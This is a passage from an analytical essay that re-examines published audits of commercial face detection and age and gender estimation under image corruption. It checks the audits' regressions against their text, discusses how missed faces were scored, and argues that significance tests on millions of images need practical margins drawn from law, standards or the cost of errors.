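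Comparisons between two corruptions are also still valid, because the runaway amount is the same in both ratios and cancels out when one is divided by the other. In Adience, the odds ratio is 3,299,654 for Gaussian noise and 276,643 for brightness, so the odds of an error are about 12 times as high with Gaussian noise as with a change in brightness. The separate regressions give about 17 for Amazon, 39 for Microsoft and 2.5 for Google, so this combined figure also hides large differences between providers.

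The same cancellation appears in a much larger dataset. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis (2023), in *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets*, modelled which of 5.7 million US flights in 2000 were diverted. They used probit regression, which is similar to logistic regression. Between the 15th and 20th rounds of fitting, the coefficient for American Airlines grew from 2.49 to 3.36 and the coefficient for Alaska Airlines grew from 2.59 to 3.45, while the terms unrelated to the airline were stable. The difference between the two airlines changed only from 0.10 to 0.09.

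Extra observations can fix separation when a rare outcome is missing from a category by chance, but they would not help the audit, because a clean image scores zero by definition. The simplest remedy is to leave out the clean rows and make one of the corruptions the reference. Judging by the number of rows, Dooley and colleagues left out the clean rows in their regressions with interactions between personal characteristics. For Casual Conversations, these regressions use 4,824,900 rows, or exactly 75 versions of each of 21,444 photographs for three providers. The main regression uses 4,889,232 rows, or exactly 76 versions of each.

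Another remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty that stops any estimate from becoming infinite. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis used penalties of this kind on the flight data and got coefficients of 1.08 and 1.17 for the two airlines, still 0.09 apart. For the audit, though, a finite odds ratio would be little more informative than an infinite one, because it would reflect the size of the dataset more than the harm done by the corruption. In the simplest case, where the model has terms only for the version of the image, the correction amounts to adding half an error and half a non-error to each category. Half an error in 45,000 clean rows gives odds of about 1 in 90,000. A corruption with an error rate of 30% would have an odds ratio of about 38,000. Doubling the number of clean photographs would raise that ratio to about 77,000.

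Removing the corruption terms from the model would also eliminate the infinite values, but Rusch et al. and Correia et al. both advise against dropping a predictor for this reason. Doing so omits one of the strongest influences on the outcome and changes the other estimates.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

Some statements in the audit's text do not match its regressions. For example, when comparing face detection with gender estimation on Casual Conversations, Dooley and colleagues report detection error rates of 43% for zoom blur and 29% for Gaussian noise. Those rates imply an odds ratio of about 1.8 between the two corruptions. The regression for that dataset gives 8 for all providers together and 27 for Amazon alone, so at least one of the two percentages must come from another source.

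The conflicting statements about gender in UTKFace matter more. Dooley and colleagues report that men and women both have error rates of around 9.0%, with no significant difference. In the main regression, however, men have an odds ratio of 0.953 with a t-value of −16, which is significant by the paper's own standard. Dooley and colleagues also write that UTKFace is the exception where the services did better on men.

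The 9.0% error rate that the paper gives for both men and women probably covers only Amazon and Microsoft. The number of rows in the regression of age and gender for UTKFace fits those two providers best, and weighting the odds from that regression by the number of photographs in each age group gives an error rate of about 9.0% for both men and women. Parts of the paper also still describe a study of those two companies. If the figure does cover only those two, it leaves out Google's service, which has by far the largest gap in favour of men.

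The comparison between men and women also depends on age. In UTKFace, 34% of the men's photographs show someone over about 45, compared with 20% of the women's, and the oldest people have the highest error rates. This is why men have about the same error rate as women overall, even though their rate is slightly lower than that of women of the same age. The main regression adjusts for age, unlike the raw percentages. Even so, an odds ratio of 0.953 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 percentage points at an error rate of 9%, so the text is roughly right about the size of the difference and wrong only about its significance.

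For age, the text instead understates the effect shown in the tables. Dooley and colleagues also fitted models for Casual Conversations and UTKFace with age in years instead of age groups. They write that each additional ten years raises the likelihood of an error by 2.3% in Casual Conversations and 2.7% in UTKFace. But the tables give odds ratios of 1.007 and 1.004 per year, which compound over ten years to 1.007¹⁰ = 1.072 and 1.004¹⁰ = 1.041, or increases of about 7% and 4%. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. The distinction between odds and probability doesn't explain it either, since at an error rate of 9%, a 7.2% rise in the odds is still a 6.5% rise in the probability.

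Using a single ratio per year also assumes that the log-odds rise by the same amount with each year of age. That suits Casual Conversations, where all the participants are adults and the odds rise from each age group to the next, but not UTKFace, where the classifiers make fewer errors on middle-aged people than on the young or the old. The tables include the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as a model fits more closely and rises with each extra term, so lower is better. For Casual Conversations, the model with age in years scores 2,393,432, better than the 2,395,496 for the model with age groups. For UTKFace, the model with age groups is better, at 3,087,763 against 3,093,066. The 4% per decade in UTKFace is therefore an average over a fall in errors between childhood and middle age and a steeper rise afterwards.

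## What corruption did to commercial age and gender estimates

The regressions described so far concern face counts. Dooley and colleagues also analysed age and gender estimates, but only Amazon's. The age and gender regressions therefore control for the type of corruption but have no provider term.

Amazon's service gave the wrong gender for 9.1% of clean Casual Conversations images and 21.6% of corrupted ones, and the average error in its age estimates rose from 5.9 to 8.3 years. The paper does not explain how photographs were scored when the service found no face, and the published tables suggest that neither pair of figures measures exactly what it appears to.

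### Gender errors on Casual Conversations

Dooley and colleagues based their main gender result on this dataset because its participants stated their own gender. Amazon's service tries to estimate something slightly different, since its labels describe appearance. The researchers say they excluded participants who gave another gender or none.

The regression covers only photographs of people who called themselves male or female. Its 1,556,328 rows are exactly 76 versions of each of those 20,478 photographs. For a clean, brightly lit picture of a lighter-skinned woman in the reference age group, the odds of a gender error are 0.041, which is an error rate of 3.9%. Dim light, darker skin and being male each raise the rate a little, to about 7% at most, so the average for clean images cannot be 9.1%. Weighting the groups by size gives an average of about 4.8% for clean images and 17.8% for corrupted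 ones.

The likely explanation is the other 966 photographs, of people who gave another gender or none. Counting all of them as errors, because neither of Amazon's answers can match their label, gives error rates of 9.1% and 21.5%, almost exactly the published figures. The same adjustment raises the regression's error rates from just under 60% to 61% for zoom blur and from about 29% to 32% for Gaussian noise, matching the paper. Corruption therefore probably did more relative damage than the paper claims. Errors rose nearly fourfold among people whom the service could have labelled correctly, compared with just over twofold in the published figures.

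The damage varied widely by type of corruption. Besides zoom blur, the worst were the three kinds of noise, snow and frost, with error rates of 26% to 29%, followed by contrast at 19%. Error rates for the other eight were between 5% and 9%. Dooley and colleagues write that neither frosted-glass blur nor elastic transformation differed significantly from clean images. Their table supports this for the blur, but elastic transformation has an odds ratio of 1.122 and a t-value of 3.3, a tiny effect that is still significant by their standard.

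### How the audit scored missed faces

All four gender regressions have 76 rows for every eligible photograph, except for six photographs missing from UTKFace. Dropping the images in which the service found no face would have lowered the row counts, so the researchers must have scored those images as either right or wrong.

The age regression for Casual Conversations seems to leave out images in which the service found no face. It has 1,538,072 rows out of a possible 1,629,744, so 5.6% are missing, and the missing rows are concentrated in zoom blur. The standard error for zoom blur is 0.080, against 0.075 for nearly every other corruption, and a larger standard error means fewer rows. The difference implies that between 44% and 49% of the zoom-blurred rows are missing, which is close to the 43% error rate that the paper gives for face detection under zoom blur.

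Amazon's service therefore found a face in at most 56% of the zoom-blurred images. If missed faces counted as correct, the gender error rate could not exceed 56%, even if the service mislabeled every face it found. The regression estimate is nearly 60%, so at least some of the missed faces must count as errors.

The MIAP results suggest the same thing. For women whose age the annotators could not judge, the regression implies a gender error rate of 64% on *clean* images, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of these faces are probably small or hidden, so counting undetected faces as gender errors would explain the figure.

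If that rule applies throughout, a rough estimate from the two regressions on Casual Conversations is that missed faces account for a little under half of the increase in gender errors, and worse labels for the rest. The service missed the face in about 5.7% of corrupted images and gave the wrong label in about another 12%, which together make up the 17.8% error rate. It therefore mislabeled about 13% of the faces it detected, compared with about 5% on clean images. With Gaussian noise, the service still found a face at least 90% of the time, so most of the errors were wrong labels.

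A changed face count can also be harmless. On Adience, zoom blur changed Amazon's face count in more than 10% of images (a rough calculation from the published ratios), but the gender error rate was under 2%. The service had probably detected an extra face in the background or missed one there, while still labelling the main face correctly.

No published rule confirms this. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (Dooley, 2022), a thesis proposal that reprints the analysis, gives the same figures and does not mention missed faces. The follow-up study's public code corrupts the images and sends them to the services, but it does not include the data-management scripts. It is also unclear how Dooley and colleagues chose between faces when a service detected several. This matters most for MIAP, where one picture can show several people with different labels.

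### More errors on men

Men had higher odds of a gender error than women in all four datasets. The size of the gap varied enormously, and it bore little relation to the gap in face detection:

| Dataset | Odds ratio for gender errors, men relative to women | Odds ratio for changed face counts, men relative to women (Amazon only) |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| Casual Conversations | 1.11 | 1.15 |
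| MIAP | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| UTKFace | 2.82 | 1.01 |

On Casual Conversations, the ratio of 1.11 is a gap of about 1.4 percentage points on corrupted images, and missed faces could explain much of it. Missed faces can't explain the gaps on Adience and UTKFace, because corruption changed the face count about equally often for men and women. Those gaps are also far larger. For people aged 25 to 35 in Adience, the regression implies that Gaussian noise caused gender errors for roughly 28% of women and 45% of men.

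These ratios describe clean and corrupted images together, because the model has no term that lets the gap between men and women change with corruption. They do not by themselves show a robustness gap.

One possible cause is that classifiers tend to return "female" when an image contains little usable information. They would then be right about most women and wrong about most men on those images, without being any better at reading women's faces. The audit does not give separate counts of men labelled as women and women labelled as men on corrupted images, so this explanation can't be checked from its results.

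The Adience ratio has another problem. The regression implies that Amazon's service got the gender wrong on only about 0.6% of clean photographs, or some 90 of 14,919. That seems too low, because 39% of those photographs show children under 15, many of them babies, whose gender is hard for anyone to tell. On clean UTKFace images of the youngest group, the same service misclassified about 11% of girls and 26% of boys. Perhaps the researchers compared Amazon's predictions on corrupted Adience images with its predictions on the clean ones, rather than with the annotators' labels. If so, the ratio of 2.07 would mean that corruption changed or removed the predicted gender more often for men than for women, which is closer to a robustness gap but would not measure accuracy.

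### Children and older people

Gender estimation in Adience did not follow the age pattern of face detection. Compared with infants aged 0 to 2, the odds of a gender error were:

| Age | Odds ratio for a gender error |
|---|---|
| 3–7 | 1.09 |
| 8–14 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.68 |
| 25–35 | 0.51 |
| 36–45 | 0.56 |
| 46–59 | 0.62 |
| 60+ | 0.82 |

The odds of a gender error were about half as high for adults aged 25 to 35 as for infants. But in face detection, Amazon's odds of an error were 42% higher for those adults than for infants. Both results are plausible, because a baby's face may be easy to detect but give few clues to gender.

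The odds of a gender error are about 60% higher for people over 60 than for people aged 25 to 35 (0.82 / 0.51 ≈ 1.6).

Older people do not have higher odds of a gender error in every dataset. In MIAP, their odds are 0.70 times those of middle-aged people. In UTKFace, the middle group's odds are only 0.18 times the youngest group's, and the odds fall by 23% per decade in a model that uses age in years. Age makes little difference in Casual Conversations, where everyone is an adult, and its direction depends on the model. Older people have higher odds when the model uses age groups, but the odds fall slightly with each year when it uses age in years. The evidence that corrupted photographs of older people produce more errors is therefore much weaker for gender estimation than for face detection.

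### What the age regression measures

The audit used the midpoint of Amazon's age range as the age estimate. The regression for Casual Conversations suggests that the average error of 5.9 years is a mean error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, rather than a mean absolute error.

The regression is an ordinary linear one, with an outcome in years. For a clean, brightly lit picture of a lighter-skinned woman, it gives

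difference = −20.1 + 0.634 × age

The difference is −7.5 years at age 20 and +24.2 years at age 70. An absolute error cannot be negative, so the outcome must be a signed difference. If it is the estimate minus the true age, the service estimates about 12 for the 20-year-old and 94 for the 70-year-old. If it is the true age minus the estimate, the estimates are about 27 and 46, which is much more plausible. On that reading, the service overestimates young people's ages and underestimates old people's.

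The headline figures of 5.9 and 8.3 years fit this reading, because the difference between them is almost exactly the average of the fifteen corruption terms, about 2.5 years. So Amazon's estimates were probably too low by an average of 5.9 years for clean images and 8.3 years for corrupted ones. The typical error was probably larger than either figure, since the remaining errors have a standard deviation of about 10 years even after the statistical model accounts for age, gender and corruption.

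Age estimates commonly skew towards the middle of the age range. When a program is unsure of a person's age, guessing near the average age in its training images keeps the expected error small. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in SwinAge, a program built to check declared ages in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. In tests on 283,515 enrolment photographs and seven public datasets, SwinAge overestimated younger people's ages and underestimated older people's, with the change at around 30 to 40 years old. In the audit's regression, the change comes at about 32.

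The pull toward middle age was much weaker in SwinAge. On the enrolment photographs, its estimates were on average 0.3 years too high for people under 20 and 2.2 years too low for people aged 60 and over. On CACD2000, a collection of celebrity photographs, they were 5.8 years too high and 8.8 years too low. Part of the difference between SwinAge and the audit may come from image quality, since 75 of every 76 images in the audit were corrupted before any dropped out.

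Even a small shift in estimated age can matter at an age limit. Athar and colleagues calculate that if an official used only SwinAge's estimates to decide who had turned 60, 21.4% of people aged 60 or over would be classed as under 60, but only 2.6% of younger people would be classed as 60 or over.

The other terms in the audit's regression also show whether estimates shifted up or down, not how accurate they were. Amazon's estimates were about 2.9 years higher for men than for women of the same age, and 1.9 years lower for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. Gaussian noise lowered them by 6.5 years, which could make a young person's estimate more accurate. In the model, the estimate for a 25-year-old woman goes from 4 years too old to 2 years too young, while the estimate for a 65-year-old goes from 21 years too young to nearly 28. The model has no term that lets the effect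 of noise vary with age, so it assumes that noise lowers everyone's estimate equally. If that is true, noise mostly harms older people, but because the equal shift is an assumption, the result is a reason to test for an age gap and not evidence of one.

The audit's age regression for UTKFace doesn't help either, because its outcome cannot be in years. The difference between men and women is 0.135, which would be seven weeks, and the residual standard deviation is only 0.32. Both numbers would make sense for a yes-or-no outcome. The table may actually show gender errors on detected faces, because its outcome is higher for men and falls with age, as in the UTKFace gender regression. If so, men's gender error rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than women's even after leaving out missed faces.

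### Two-Face: three services and three filters

The Two-Face audit by Jaiswal and colleagues covers Microsoft and Face++ as well as Amazon. It used three main datasets:

| Dataset | Photographs | Groups compared | Photographs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet | 1,600 | Black and white men and women | 400, of 20 celebrities |
| FairFace | 7,000 | Men and women of seven ethnicities | 500 |
| Chicago Face Database | 597 | Men and women of four ethnicities | 52 to 104 |

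The researchers altered the photographs with GIMP, a free image editor. One filter added grainy coloured noise, and another, called spread, swapped nearby pixels at random. They used a third, which imitated newspaper print, only on the high-resolution Chicago portraits because it distorted the smaller pictures too heavily. The filters are ordinary and not designed to fool any particular program, though the researchers call the altered images adversarial. They applied each filter at one strength per dataset, whereas the Maryland audit used five severity levels.

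An age estimate counted as correct if it was within four years of the true age. The researchers then subtracted the accuracy of the worst group from that of the best. The table gives these gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset | Version | Gender: Amazon | Gender: Microsoft | Gender: Face++ | Age: Amazon | Age: Microsoft | Age: Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSet | Clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
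| CelebSet | Noise | 1.8 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| CelebSet | Spread | 5.5 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| FairFace | Clean | 10.0 | 20.2 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| FairFace | Noise | 73.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| FairFace | Spread | 14.0 | 22.4 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 18.8 | 13.4 |
| Chicago | Clean | 7.7 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 33.3 | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| Chicago | Noise | 20.1 | 4.8 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
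| Chicago | Newsprint | 71.8 | 11.5 | 93.3 | 42.7 | 21.1 | 44.3 |

The gap between groups in the accuracy of gender estimates was wider on filtered photographs than on clean ones in 17 of 18 cases. The gap for age estimates widened in only six. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that some of the age gaps shrank because accuracy fell sharply for everyone. The groups combine gender with ethnicity, so none of these figures compares younger people with older ones.

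Missed faces count as errors here too. On CelebSet with added noise, Amazon's service found only 20 faces in 1,600 photographs, and its reported gender accuracy was 1.5%. The 1.8-point gap in that row therefore comes from a service that failed on nearly everyone. On clean FairFace photographs, Microsoft's service found 82% of the faces and had a gender accuracy of about 80%, so almost all its errors were missed faces.

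The largest gaps have a different cause. Amazon's service found a face in every newsprint portrait from the Chicago database, yet its gender accuracy was 72 points higher for white women than for Black men. On two smaller sets from the same source, one of 88 multiracial Americans and one of 142 people from India, Amazon's service was about 60 points less accurate for men than for women with the same filter, while Face++ was more than 60 points less accurate for women. If the filter simply made one gender harder to recognise, the two services would be unlikely to show such large gaps in opposite directions. More likely, Amazon's classifier tended to label bad images "female" and Face++'s tended to label them "male". That would also fit the high error rates for men in the Maryland audit, at least on Adience and UTKFace.

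Jaiswal and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, but the largest gender gaps, at 70 points, are far outside the range of sampling error. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin on a gap is about 6 points either way for two FairFace groups of 500, and about 17 for Chicago groups of 52 and 104. Microsoft's gap of 1.0 points on clean Chicago portraits, by contrast, comes from a single photograph of one of 104 Black women.

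The age gaps are harder to judge because each one compares the best group with the worst. Even if all 14 FairFace groups had the same true accuracy, say 40%, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically differ by about 7 points by chance. Face++'s gap on clean photographs was 9.4 points, which is not much larger. The Chicago database has eight smaller groups, and with accuracy near 50%, chance would typically produce a gap of about 17 points. The reported gaps on its clean portraits were 25 to 33 points. In CelebSet, each group's 400 photographs show only 20 people, so the results depend heavily on which celebrities are in each group.

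## The view that significance on millions of images says little

Dooley and colleagues found nearly every difference they looked for. In the main face-detection regressions of their 2021 audit, all 17 terms for age, gender, skin type and lighting are statistically significant, with absolute t-values above 9. When every comparison passes the test this easily, significance does not distinguish important gaps from trivial ones.

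Statisticians have long warned about this. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) wrote about information systems research, where the Internet had made samples of well over 10,000 observations common. By comparison, the audit's regression for UTKFace has about five million rows. In very large samples, p-values fall quickly to zero, so a researcher who relies on them alone can claim support for a result of no practical importance. Lin and colleagues surveyed large-sample papers in their field and found many that supported a hypothesis with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient, which gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

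In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) addressed the wider misuse of p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, sets out six principles. The third is that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, since a true claim does not become false when p rises from 0.049 to 0.051. The fifth is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, because with enough data even a tiny effect will give a low p-value.

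### Why p-values shrink as samples grow

Suppose a service has an error rate *p* on some group, and a tester sends it *n* independent photographs of people in that group. The expected number of errors is *np*. Each photograph adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of that number, so the standard deviation is √[*np*(1 − *p*)], which grows more slowly than *np* as *n* increases. Dividing by *n* gives the standard deviation of the measured error rate, √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], which halves whenever the number of photographs quadruples.

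The test statistic *z* is the gap between two groups divided by its standard error. With *n* photographs in each group,

*z* = √*n* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ]

Everything after √*n* depends only on the two error rates. If they differ at all, *z* keeps growing as the tester adds photographs and eventually passes 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance. The t-values in the audit's regressions grow in the same way.

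Error rates of 9.0% and 9.1%, for example, differ by one error per 1,000 images. The table shows the calculation for this difference at three sample sizes. The largest is about the number of rows for each gender in the UTKFace regression, and the middle one is about the number of photographs those rows came from. The calculation treats every row as independent, but rows from the same photograph are not independent.

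| Number in each group | Standard error (points) | *z* | p-value | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| 11,000 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 million | 0.026 | 3.9 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

The gap is the same in all three lines, but the p-value ranges from 0.94 to 0.0001. The gap becomes significant at about 632,000 rows per group.

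The last column gives the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, and 80% of the time it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap, so the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 2.5 million rows per group, that is a difference of seven errors per 10,000 images.

Some of the audit's statistically significant differences are small. For Microsoft's service on Adience, Dooley and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.022 for men relative to women, with a t-value of 3.7 and p < 0.01. At an error rate of 15%, that ratio is a gap of 0.3 percentage points. Even at 50%, where a given odds ratio produces the largest gap, it would be only about half a point.

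If the assumptions hold, a small p-value still makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the direction of the observed difference is usually right. But as Wasserstein and Lazar explain, a small p-value can also be a sign that the assumptions are wrong, and one of the assumptions here is that the rows are independent.

### Correcting for many tests

The 2022 follow-up used Holm's correction, which limits false positives from running many tests. The correction does not filter out real gaps that are too small to matter.

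In a large sample, even a tiny gap can remain significant after correction for multiple tests. For the 28 pairs of age groups in Adience, the strictest cut-off is a p-value of 0.0018, or a *z* of 3.12 instead of 1.96. A gap of 0.1 points would then need about 1.6 million rows per group instead of 632,000. With 2.5 million rows per group, it passes, and would do so even if it had the smallest p-value among 500 tests. The cut-off for *z* rises very slowly with the number of tests, while *z* for a given gap rises with the square root of the number of rows.

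Rank tests, which the follow-up used instead of the regressions, have the same property. Dooley and colleagues note that their tests allow for differences in sample size between groups. This answers the concern that there are fewer photographs of older people, but it doesn't affect how small a gap the tests can detect.

### The case for large samples

Large samples are still worth collecting, because the small standard error that makes a trivial gap significant also shows how trivial it is. With 2.5 million independent images per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.1 points runs from 0.05 to 0.15. With 11,000 it runs from −0.66 to 0.86, and with 1,000 from −2.4 to 2.6. The largest sample gives by far the best evidence that the gap is small. Readers can't see this from the three stars alone, so the remedy is to publish the gap in percentage points with its interval.

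Large samples are also necessary for finding gaps that do matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 9% and 10%, a tester needs about 13,500 independent photographs in each group. The audit has 66,662 photographs, but dividing people by several characteristics at once can leave very few in a group. UTKFace supplied only ten photographs of women aged 65 or over whose ethnicity is labelled "Others", and five of men in the same category. Casual Conversations supplied 100 frames of dimly lit, darker-skinned women aged 65 or over. If their error rate were 12.5%, the average in dim light, the 95% margin would be about 6.5 points either way, even if every frame showed a different person. Five million corrupted images do not narrow that margin, because corrupting the same 100 frames adds no new people.

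So the audit is probably so large that its significance tests aren't informative about men and women overall. It probably still has too few images of the intersectional groups that many people worry about most to settle much about them.

Large p-values are also easy to misread. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (August 2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner call reading p ≥ 0.05 as "no difference" one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. They explain that a non-significant result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that one exists and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it. The follow-up audit may contain an example. Dooley and colleagues report "no bias" between men and women in one of their 24 combinations of detector and dataset, presumably because the confidence interval for its odds ratio included 1. An interval that includes 1 would not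 by itself show that there is no gap.

### Testing against a margin

A better test would check whether the gap is larger than some amount that people care about. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces this idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 suggested testing whether two means differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard version, two one-sided tests, and recommends fixing the margin in advance so that a researcher can't look at the result and then pick a margin that gives the preferred answer.

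With a margin of one percentage point, and the middle line of the table above, the test goes like this:

1. Fix the margin before seeing the data: one point in either direction.
2. Measure the gap and its standard error. Here they are 0.1 and 0.387 points.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true gap is +1 point or more. The measured gap is (0.1 − 1)/0.387 = −2.33 standard errors from that limit. This is below −1.645, the 5% cut-off for a test in one direction, so reject the hypothesis.
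4. Test the hypothesis that the true gap is −1 point or less. The result is (0.1 + 1)/0.387 = 2.84, above 1.645, so reject this one too.
5. Having rejected both, conclude that the gap is smaller than one point.

Both tests can use the full 5% level because the true gap can't be both above +1 and below −1, so at most one rejection can be a mistake. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, here −0.54 to 0.74, lies entirely inside the margin.

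An equivalence test can establish that a gap is negligible, but failing it does not establish that the gap matters. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes an extension that also tests whether the effect lies beyond the margin on either side. A gap counts as one that matters only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors outside the margin. If neither conclusion is possible, the verdict is undecided. The table applies this extension to five invented results, again treating all images as independent.

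| Error rates | Number in each group | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Ordinary test | Verdict with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% and 9.1% | 2.5 million | 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant | Negligible |
| 9.0% and 9.1% | 11,000 | −0.66 to 0.86 | Not significant | Negligible |
| 9.0% and 9.1% | 1,000 | −2.4 to 2.6 | Not significant | Undecided |
| 9.0% and 10.2% | 11,000 | 0.4 to 2.0 | Significant | Undecided |
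| 9.0% and 12.0% | 11,000 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Significant | Matters |

The ordinary test gives the first, fourth and fifth results the same label, although one gap is negligible, one may or may not be large enough to matter, and one clearly is. It also doesn't distinguish the second result from the third.

More data will usually turn "undecided" into one of the other verdicts, but not if the true gap is very close to the margin. The gender gap in face detection on Adience is 1.0 points, so with a one-point margin no realistic sample would settle it. The verdict also depends on the choice of margin. The measured gender gaps on Adience, Casual Conversations and MIAP (1.0, 0.7 and 1.7 points) are all outside a half-point margin but inside a two-point one. Some of the age gaps are less sensitive to this choice. Among women in UTKFace, for instance, the error rate is 3.6 points higher at 65 and over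 than at 19 to 45, a gap larger than either margin. Whether the intervals around these figures are narrow enough for a firm verdict depends on the number of independent observations.

The Maryland audits did not set a margin, and statistics can't supply one.

### Where a margin could come from

American employment law has the best-known candidate. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects members of one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones falls below the line, since 35/50 is 70%. The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms,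 and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. (Enforcement is another matter: in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.)

The rule is a precedent for a threshold that does not shrink as the sample grows. Its 80% figure is much harder to justify for classifier errors, because the result depends on whether one compares success rates or error rates. In the UTKFace example, the error rates are 8.3% for younger women and 11.9% for older women. The older women's success rate is 96% of the younger women's, which passes, but the younger women's error rate is 70% of the older women's, which would fail. Selection rates are rates of success, so a literal reading would compare success rates and allow large gaps in error rates. A service with a 1% error rate for one group could have an error rate of up to 20.8% for another and still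 pass.

US courts have also used statistical significance as a threshold. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about Mexican Americans on Texas grand juries, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make random selection suspect. This is nearly the same as requiring a *z* above 1.96, so very small differences can also pass it in large samples.

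The appeals courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), about 90% of white candidates and 78% of Black candidates passed a written promotion exam. The difference was 2.68 standard deviations, but the Second Circuit did not consider it substantial enough, partly because it would have lost significance if two more Black candidates had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests on police officers' hair, the First Circuit refused to require practical significance, partly because it saw no precise way to define it.

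Neither decision gives an auditor a number to apply. The "two more candidates" argument would also miss the large-sample problem, because it checks for results that depend on a handful of people. In the example with 2.5 million images per group, the gap of 0.1 points would stay significant until about 1,240 errors disappeared. The result would therefore pass the check, even though 1,240 errors amount to only one image in 2,000.

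ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) is an international standard for testing systems that recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other characteristics. Before the evaluation starts, testers must write a plan that states the effect size they are interested in, the sample they need, and their target rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good support for fixing a margin in advance. However, the standard leaves it to regulators or procurement rules to decide what gap is acceptable, and it excludes gender and age estimation. ISO/IEC marked it for revision in January 2025.

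The standard allows testers to express a gap as either a difference or a ratio. In its own example, error rates of 10% and 20% differ by 10 percentage points or by a factor of two. Anyone who sets a margin has to specify which of these it limits, because a limit of one percentage point is strict when the error rate is 50% but lets the rate double when it is 1%.

The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020), in force since July 2021, requires companies that supply facial recognition to state and local agencies to make independent testing possible. If a test finds "material unfair performance differences" between groups, including groups defined by age or gender, the company must develop and carry out a plan to mitigate them within 90 days of receiving the results.

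Dooley and colleagues believe that their benchmark meets this definition. (They cite Bill 6281, a privacy bill that did not pass; the enacted one was 6280.) It is hard to establish from significance tests that a difference is "material", because the law does not define the word, which would be redundant if every detectable difference qualified. The difference must also be "unfair", which an error rate alone cannot show. The law covers only technology that agencies use to identify people, verify who they are or track them persistently. It could apply to face detection as the first step in such a system, but not to a shop or website that only estimates customers' ages.

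The same law sets one numerical threshold, requiring agencies to explain how they will address error rates above 1%, in a passage that begins with false matches. The threshold applies to the level of error, not to the gap between groups. A service with error rates of 6% for both groups would exceed it with no gap, while one with rates of 0.2% and 0.9% would stay below it even though one group's rate is 4.5 times the other's.

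That leaves the cost of an error to the people who use the service, which is the most defensible basis for a margin and takes the most work. In the simplest case,

margin = largest acceptable difference in average cost per person ÷ cost of one error

The operator of a website that checks ages by photograph might decide that the average time lost to errors per check should not differ by more than one second between any two groups. If an error means retaking the photograph, which takes 30 seconds, the margin for the gap in error rates is 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. If it means spending ten minutes finding and uploading an identity document, the margin is 1/600, or 0.17 points. A gap of one point would be acceptable in the first case and six times too large in the second. The one-second limit is still a value judgment, but customers and regulators can understand and debate it.

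Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an error shuts someone out of a service, the operator may reasonably want a much smaller margin, or a way to appeal, which reduces the harm from each error rather than the number of errors.

Amazon recommends using its gender labels for crowd statistics, where the harm from mislabelling is a wrong total. If a crowd is half women and the service mislabels 5% of men and 4% of women, it will report 50.5% women. The error in the total here is half the gap between the two rates, so a business that needs the share of women to within one percentage point can tolerate a gap of two points. In a crowd that is 90% men, the same error rates would produce a report of 14.1% women instead of 10%, and the figure would still be 13.2% if the service mislabelled 4% of both groups.

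## The view that the gap lies in the photographs, labels and scoring

A gap can be large and statistically certain even if a classifier works equally well on every group's faces. For example, the older people in a dataset may be further from the camera, or the annotators may have tended to label people "older" when the picture was unclear. Either would raise the error rate on the pictures labelled "older".

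Dooley and colleagues leave this possibility open in their 2021 audit. They make no claim about causes, and write that they had too few datasets and services to investigate causes with a mixed-effects model. Such a model treats the gap in each dataset as an average gap plus a deviation specific to that dataset, and estimates how large the deviations tend to be.

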